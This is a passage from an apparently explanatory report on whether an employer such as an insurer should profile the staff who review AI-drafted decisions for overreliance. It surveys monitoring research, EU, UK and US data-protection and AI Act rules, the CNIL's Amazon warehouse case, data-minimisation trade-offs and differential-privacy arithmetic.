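Monitoring also affects people regardless of how the employer later uses the data. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitoring had a small correlation with stress (0.11) and almost none with performance (−0.01). Job satisfaction was slightly lower among monitored people, and behaviour that harms the employer was slightly more common. Ravid and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions about stress and performance in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, and found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

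An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. In *Electronic performance monitoring and social context* (1995), Aiello and Kolb had students enter data on computers. Skilled students entered more when monitored, while less skilled students entered less. Students who believed the computer could monitor only their group's output showed no sign of slacking off.

Most of this research measures how much work people do, which isn't the insurer's main concern. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) is closer to that concern. It found that people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on an automated aid. This is some evidence that reviewers would check better if they expected to answer for their decisions. It supports examining the decisions, but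 it gives the insurer no reason to record typing or mouse movements.

### Uses beyond the original purpose

An employer that builds profiles to improve training may later use them for pay, discipline or dismissal. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which offers guidance on the EU's AI Act, describes several systems that use records of behaviour to decide how workers are treated. One reduces drivers' pay if they have low ratings or complete trips slowly. Another suspends online tutors for a month when a score based on ratings, completed lessons and punctuality stays below four out of five for three weeks. An employer could easily use a reliance score in the same way, and a reviewer wrongly flagged as complacent could then lose income.

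After an accident, a profile can also make one person look responsible for a fault in the process. Suppose 60% of a reviewer's approvals take under ten seconds, and one approved draft causes serious harm. Even if fast and slow approvals are equally likely to miss errors, there is a 60% chance that the log will show a fast approval for that draft. To show that speed mattered, an investigator has to compare the error rates of fast and slow approvals. A single log entry can't provide that comparison, but it may look like proof to anyone who reads it after the accident.

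Profiles could also help someone choose whom to deceive. Suppose that when employees at a company disagree with the AI, 1,000 of them switch to its answer 60% of the time and the other 9,000 do so 10% of the time. A fraudster who got false payment instructions into the AI's output for 100 random employees would persuade about 15 of them, if all 100 disagreed at first. With the profiles, the fraudster could choose 100 employees from the more easily persuaded group and persuade about 60. A company selling products through an AI assistant would have a similar incentive to find easily persuaded users.

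There is some evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates in which the two were not equally persuasive. A record of how often someone has deferred to AI seems likely to be more useful for persuasion than their age, but the experiment didn't test that.

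### What the GDPR requires

If the reviewers worked in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would cover their reliance profiles, which clearly fit its definition of profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote the definition, which lists performance at work, health, reliability and behaviour among these aspects.

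The GDPR allows profiling if the employer has a legal basis for it. Consent is rarely suitable, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. Most employers rely on their legitimate interests, which requires them to show that the processing is necessary and that employees' interests don't outweigh the employer's. They must also tell employees about the profile, collect no more data than the purpose requires and delete it when they no longer need it. The GDPR's purpose limitation rule makes it hard for an employer to collect data for training and then use it to decide pay. An employee can ask to see their profile and have inaccurate data corrected.

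EU law protects health data more strongly than most other personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. An employer that used typing rhythm to look for signs of illness would therefore need one of the narrow exceptions for health data, even if it had no medical records.

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An insurer can't avoid the rule just by having a manager sign every dismissal. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a complacency score could count as the decision if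 managers nearly always followed it. Someone would have to examine the managers' own reliance on the score to find out whether they do.

The insurer would probably also need a data protection impact assessment before starting, since it would be systematically evaluating people who are in a weak position to object. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out how the insurer will reduce the risks.

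The GDPR also lets member states add their own employment rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in whether and how an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter but covers only digital labour platforms such as delivery apps. It bars them from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state and requires a human to make any decision to end someone's work.

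### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds rules for AI systems themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed many of its obligations, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also states that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from specific provisions on matters such as correcting bias.

| Rule | Date of application |
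|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including worker monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Annex III of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Some listed systems can avoid this label if they do only minor or preparatory work, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that systems that profile people can't use this exemption. An AI system that maintains reliance profiles would therefore almost certainly be high-risk. A fixed rule that a person wrote, such as flagging approvals made within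 five seconds, may not count as AI under the Act, but the GDPR would still apply.

Two of the European Commission's examples show that whether a system is classed as high-risk depends heavily on what records a platform keeps about workers and how it uses them. A tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers is not high-risk, because couriers can ignore it without penalty and the platform keeps no record of who accepted or rejected its suggestions. A shift scheduler is high-risk because it ranks workers partly by how often they accept offered shifts. A reliance profile is much more like the scheduler. The examples appear to come from the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission published for consultation, so its interpretation may still change.

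The delay also means that, for most employers, the high-risk rules won't cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to the European Union's amending regulation, this exemption also covers new copies of an unchanged product. An employer could therefore buy such a profiling product in 2028 without falling under these rules, though the GDPR would still apply.

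### The ban on inferring emotions

The ban on emotion recognition already applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* explains that the Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voices, not written text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric data for this purpose. A system that detected nervousness in a reviewer's typing rhythm could therefore be illegal, but the ban would not cover one that detected it in the words of their emails.

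Fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act, so an employer could look for it in the same keystrokes. The distinction would be hard to maintain in practice, because Epp and colleagues inferred both tiredness and nervousness from typing.

The status of trust is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission treats attitudes as equivalent to emotions so that companies can't avoid the ban by changing their terminology. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so a system that estimated trust from typing rhythm could arguably fall under the ban. A hidden Markov model that used only accepted and rejected drafts probably wouldn't, since those decisions don't appear to be biometric data.

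The safety exception wouldn't help the insurer much, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health, which excludes protecting property or preventing fraud. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor general stress or burnout. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* overview reported that a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

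### Watching the overseer

The AI Act also tries to prevent overreliance, which gives employers a reason to monitor the people who supervise AI. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs it generates for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*).

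An employer could reasonably ask how to check that its oversight works without monitoring its reviewers. A reviewer can take a course on automation bias and still approve every draft unread. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so awareness would be a poor target even if the duty were easy to enforce.

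But neither article requires deployers to profile their overseers. The required logs record the AI system's operation. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act's logging article expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result. For other uses, a deployer could test its oversight by seeding errors or auditing a sample of decisions, without building a permanent profile of each person.

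Using AI to monitor reviewers also creates another system that someone must oversee. The profiling tool would itself be high-risk, so the employer would have to tell the reviewers and their representatives about it before using it and appoint a competent person to supervise it. That person could come to accept the tool's flags without checking them, which would move the problem from the reviewers to the supervisor.

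An AI that profiled the insurer's claims reviewers would be high-risk, but the AI that drafts the decisions they review may not be. The insurance systems listed in Annex III assess risks and set prices for life and health cover, whereas this one drafts decisions on claims for broken windows. If the claims AI is not high-risk, only the literacy duty would directly address how reviewers use it. Since July 2026, that duty has required employers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

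### Amazon's warehouse scanners

According to the EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, Amazon France Logistique gave each warehouse worker a scanner that recorded tasks such as shelving and packing in real time. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million for excessive monitoring. Ashurst's *The CNIL fined AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE €32 million for excessive employee monitoring* lists three indicators that the CNIL considered illegal. Two measured periods of inactivity, and the third, the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged workers who scanned items very quickly.

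Amazon's Stow Machine Gun indicator closely resembles a complacency detector. BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine against Amazon France Logistique* explains that Amazon treated it as a measure of quality, because a worker who scans the next item almost immediately may not have checked the last one. A rule that flags an insurance reviewer for approving a draft within five seconds is based on the same reasoning.

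The CNIL objected that measuring interruptions so precisely could force workers to justify every pause. Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024) reports that the CNIL also found it excessive to keep all the data and resulting statistics for every worker for 31 days.

In December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, partly overturned the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports that the court found the indicators of work speed and inactivity lawful because they didn't exceed what the company's legitimate interests required. The court cut the fine to €15 million. It still held that Amazon had kept excessive amounts of data for unjustified periods, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

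The ruling makes it harder to argue that EU law forbids measuring how quickly someone approves AI outputs. It gives less support to a long-term profile, since Amazon lost on retention. An estimate of someone's trust or persuadability is also further from the work than a record of scanning speed, so an employer might find it harder to show that it needs one. Employee monitoring remains a priority for CNIL, whose *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists it among the three main subjects of its 2025 penalties.

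The CNIL's objection to keeping 31 days of data can be compatible with the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for six months, because the two can cover different data. The insurer could keep the AI's inputs and drafts for six months and delete the reviewers' scrolling and dwell times after a few days. If one file contained both, the insurer would need to separate them.

### Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

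The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with broadly the same rules on legal bases, transparency and impact assessments. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to choose the least intrusive means of achieving their purpose. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record attendance, partly because less intrusive methods, such as ID cards, were available. The same argument would apply to an insurer that profiled its reviewers continuously when occasional tests would be enough.

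The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's restrictions on automated decisions. Employers have more freedom to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision, let them contest it, and let them obtain human intervention.

The United States has no general federal law on workplace profiling. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages, but it has exceptions for consent and some business uses, so employers often ask staff to agree to a monitoring policy. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical inquiries about employees to those that are job-related and necessary for the business. This limit could apply if an employer deliberately looked for signs of illness in typing data.

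Some states go further. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to notify new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone or internet use, but the law doesn't limit what employers may infer from the data. California's privacy law lets employees of larger businesses see, correct and delete their data, with exceptions. From January 2027, its regulations will also require employers covered by the law to give notice, and in some cases a chance to opt out, when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant employment decisions. An insurer could therefore build the same profile lawfully in one state and face extra duties in another.

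### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The insurer can reduce most of these risks by limiting what it collects, but each limit also makes some questions harder to answer.

| Limit | What the insurer does | What becomes harder to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer event types | Records decisions and opened documents, but no typing or mouse movements | Whether the reviewer read a draft or only opened it |
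| Private scores | Calculates a score on the reviewer's device and shows it only to them | Who is missing errors |
| Short retention | Deletes detailed events after a few weeks | Whether someone's checking is slowly declining |
| Team-level reporting | Gives managers only averages | Whether a few people miss most of the errors |
| Sampled audits | Examines a random share of claims in detail | How well each individual checks |

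The insurer would probably lose the least by no longer collecting keystrokes and mouse movements. Verification sampling requires only a record of opened documents. Liu and colleagues linked some typing patterns to overreliance, but those patterns didn't support reliable judgments about individuals. The insurer would therefore lose only weak evidence about whether people check the AI's output, and it would no longer hold strong evidence of who they are.

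Private scores suit people who want to notice their own lapses. The European Commission does not class a system as high-risk if it gives feedback on voluntary training to the employee alone. A private reliance score would concern real work rather than training, so it might not be treated the same way. The insurer would also depend on reviewers to act on their scores, and those who check least may be the least interested in doing so.

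Short retention makes reliance harder to measure as the AI improves. A reviewer who handles 100 drafts per working day sees 2,200 in a 31-day period with 22 working days. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, the reviewer sees about 44 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many they catch. If 0.2% are wrong, the reviewer sees only four or five. The insurer could delete the details and keep a running count of errors caught and missed, but a count linked to a name is still a reliance profile, though a much less revealing one.

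An average can reveal more than its publisher intends. Suppose a team of 50 has an average acceptance rate of 87.0%, and after one reviewer leaves, the remaining 49 have an average of 86.8%. If nobody else's rate has changed, anyone with both figures can work out the leaver's rate:

(50 × 87.0%) − (49 × 86.8%) = 96.8%

Rounding both averages to 87% would prevent this particular calculation. Setting a minimum group size wouldn't, because both groups are large.

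Sampled audits can measure a team's complacency fairly well while revealing little about each person. If 50 reviewers each handle 2,000 drafts a month and the insurer audits a random 5%, it examines 100 drafts per reviewer. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the sample contains about two errors per reviewer, too few to judge anyone, and about 100 for the team. If the team accepted half of those errors, its estimated acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The insurer could leave detailed logging off for the other 95% of drafts, but it might then miss a lapse that lasted only an afternoon.

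### Adding noise to the figures

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about how much a published figure can reveal about one person. It works by adding random noise. The guarantee is that, for any possible result and any change to one person's data:

P(result | original data) ≤ e^ε × P(result | changed data)

Smaller values of the parameter ε give stronger protection. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the person's real data as with any other data they might have had. If a manager thought there was a 10% chance that a reviewer accepted nearly everything, seeing the result could raise that estimate to at most about 23%, even if the manager knew everyone else's data.

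A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The typical size of the noise depends on its scale:

noise scale = largest change one person's data can cause ÷ ε

An acceptance rate lies between 0 and 1. In a team of 50, changing one person's rate from 0 to 1 moves the team average by 1/50, or 0.02, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 0.02. If the rate is reported for one person alone, the same change moves it by 1, so the noise has a scale of 1.

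| Published acceptance rate | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Range containing 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 people | 0.02 | ±6 percentage points |
| Average of 10 people | 0.10 | ±30 percentage points |
| One person | 1 | ±300 percentage points |

The team's average is still useful for noticing large changes, but the individual's figure is worthless. If a reviewer actually accepts 87% of drafts, the published figure would be below 0% or above 100% about two-thirds of the time.

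No choice of ε makes an individual profile both private and useful, because the guarantee requires the result to depend very little on any one person, and a profile is useful only if it depends heavily on that person. To reduce the profile's noise to the level of the team's average, the insurer would have to set ε at 50. The privacy bound, e^ε, would then be about five sextillion (a five followed by 21 zeros), which is too loose to protect anyone.

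A supplier could claim to offer private individual profiles by protecting single decisions instead of people. One decision out of 1,000 changes a reviewer's acceptance rate by only 0.001, so a little noise can hide whether they accepted a particular draft. But the profile would still show their overall acceptance rate almost exactly, which is what a reliance profile is meant to measure.

Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If the insurer publishes the team's average every week with ε at 1, the values of ε add up to 52 over the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, each weekly report for a team of 50 would need noise with a scale of 1.04, which would make the report useless. For a department of 2,000, the scale would be 0.026. Smaller teams could get only one or two reports a year.

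The noise doesn't hide anything from whoever holds the original log. The insurer has to know who approved each claim, so differential privacy mainly limits what managers and other readers can learn from its reports. If each reviewer's device added the noise before sending a score, the insurer wouldn't receive the true score. But with ε at 1, the average for 50 people would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 5,000 people.

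### When errors harm other people

Reviewers' privacy matters, but so do the interests of the people their decisions affect. Claimants who receive wrong decisions didn't choose the AI or the reviewer, and a patient could die because a doctor approved the wrong dose. The team of 50 in the audit example handles 100,000 drafts a month, of which 2,000 are wrong. If monitoring raised the share of errors they caught from 60% to 65%, another 100 claimants a month would get the right decision. An employer that refused to collect any data would protect its staff's privacy but leave those claimants with wrong decisions.

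But the insurer should compare continuous profiling with the best less intrusive alternative as well as with no monitoring. If seeded errors and sampled audits raised the catch rate to 64%, they would correct 80 of those 100 decisions, and profiling every reviewer would correct only 20 more. Whether those 20 justify the intrusion depends on how much harm the errors do, so profiling is easier to justify for lethal doses than for small overpayments on broken windows. Nobody has shown that continuous profiling would correct even those 20, while Skitka and colleagues' experiment suggests that holding people accountable for their decisions can reduce errors without profiling.

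Aviation is a model for monitoring skilled people whose mistakes can kill. Many airlines routinely analyse flight data to find unsafe patterns. Under US rules, the Federal Aviation Administration won't use data from approved programmes to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This protection makes it easier for pilots to accept the monitoring, but the regulator gives up evidence it could have used against a careless pilot.

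Some jobs do require a judgment about a named person. An airport can't let a screener who repeatedly misses bombs keep working indefinitely, and a team average wouldn't identify that screener. Each screener's scores on projected threats would. These scores are a kind of profile, but they are based on known misses of simulated threats like the real ones screeners look for, and the airport can calculate them without recording how anyone types or moves a mouse.
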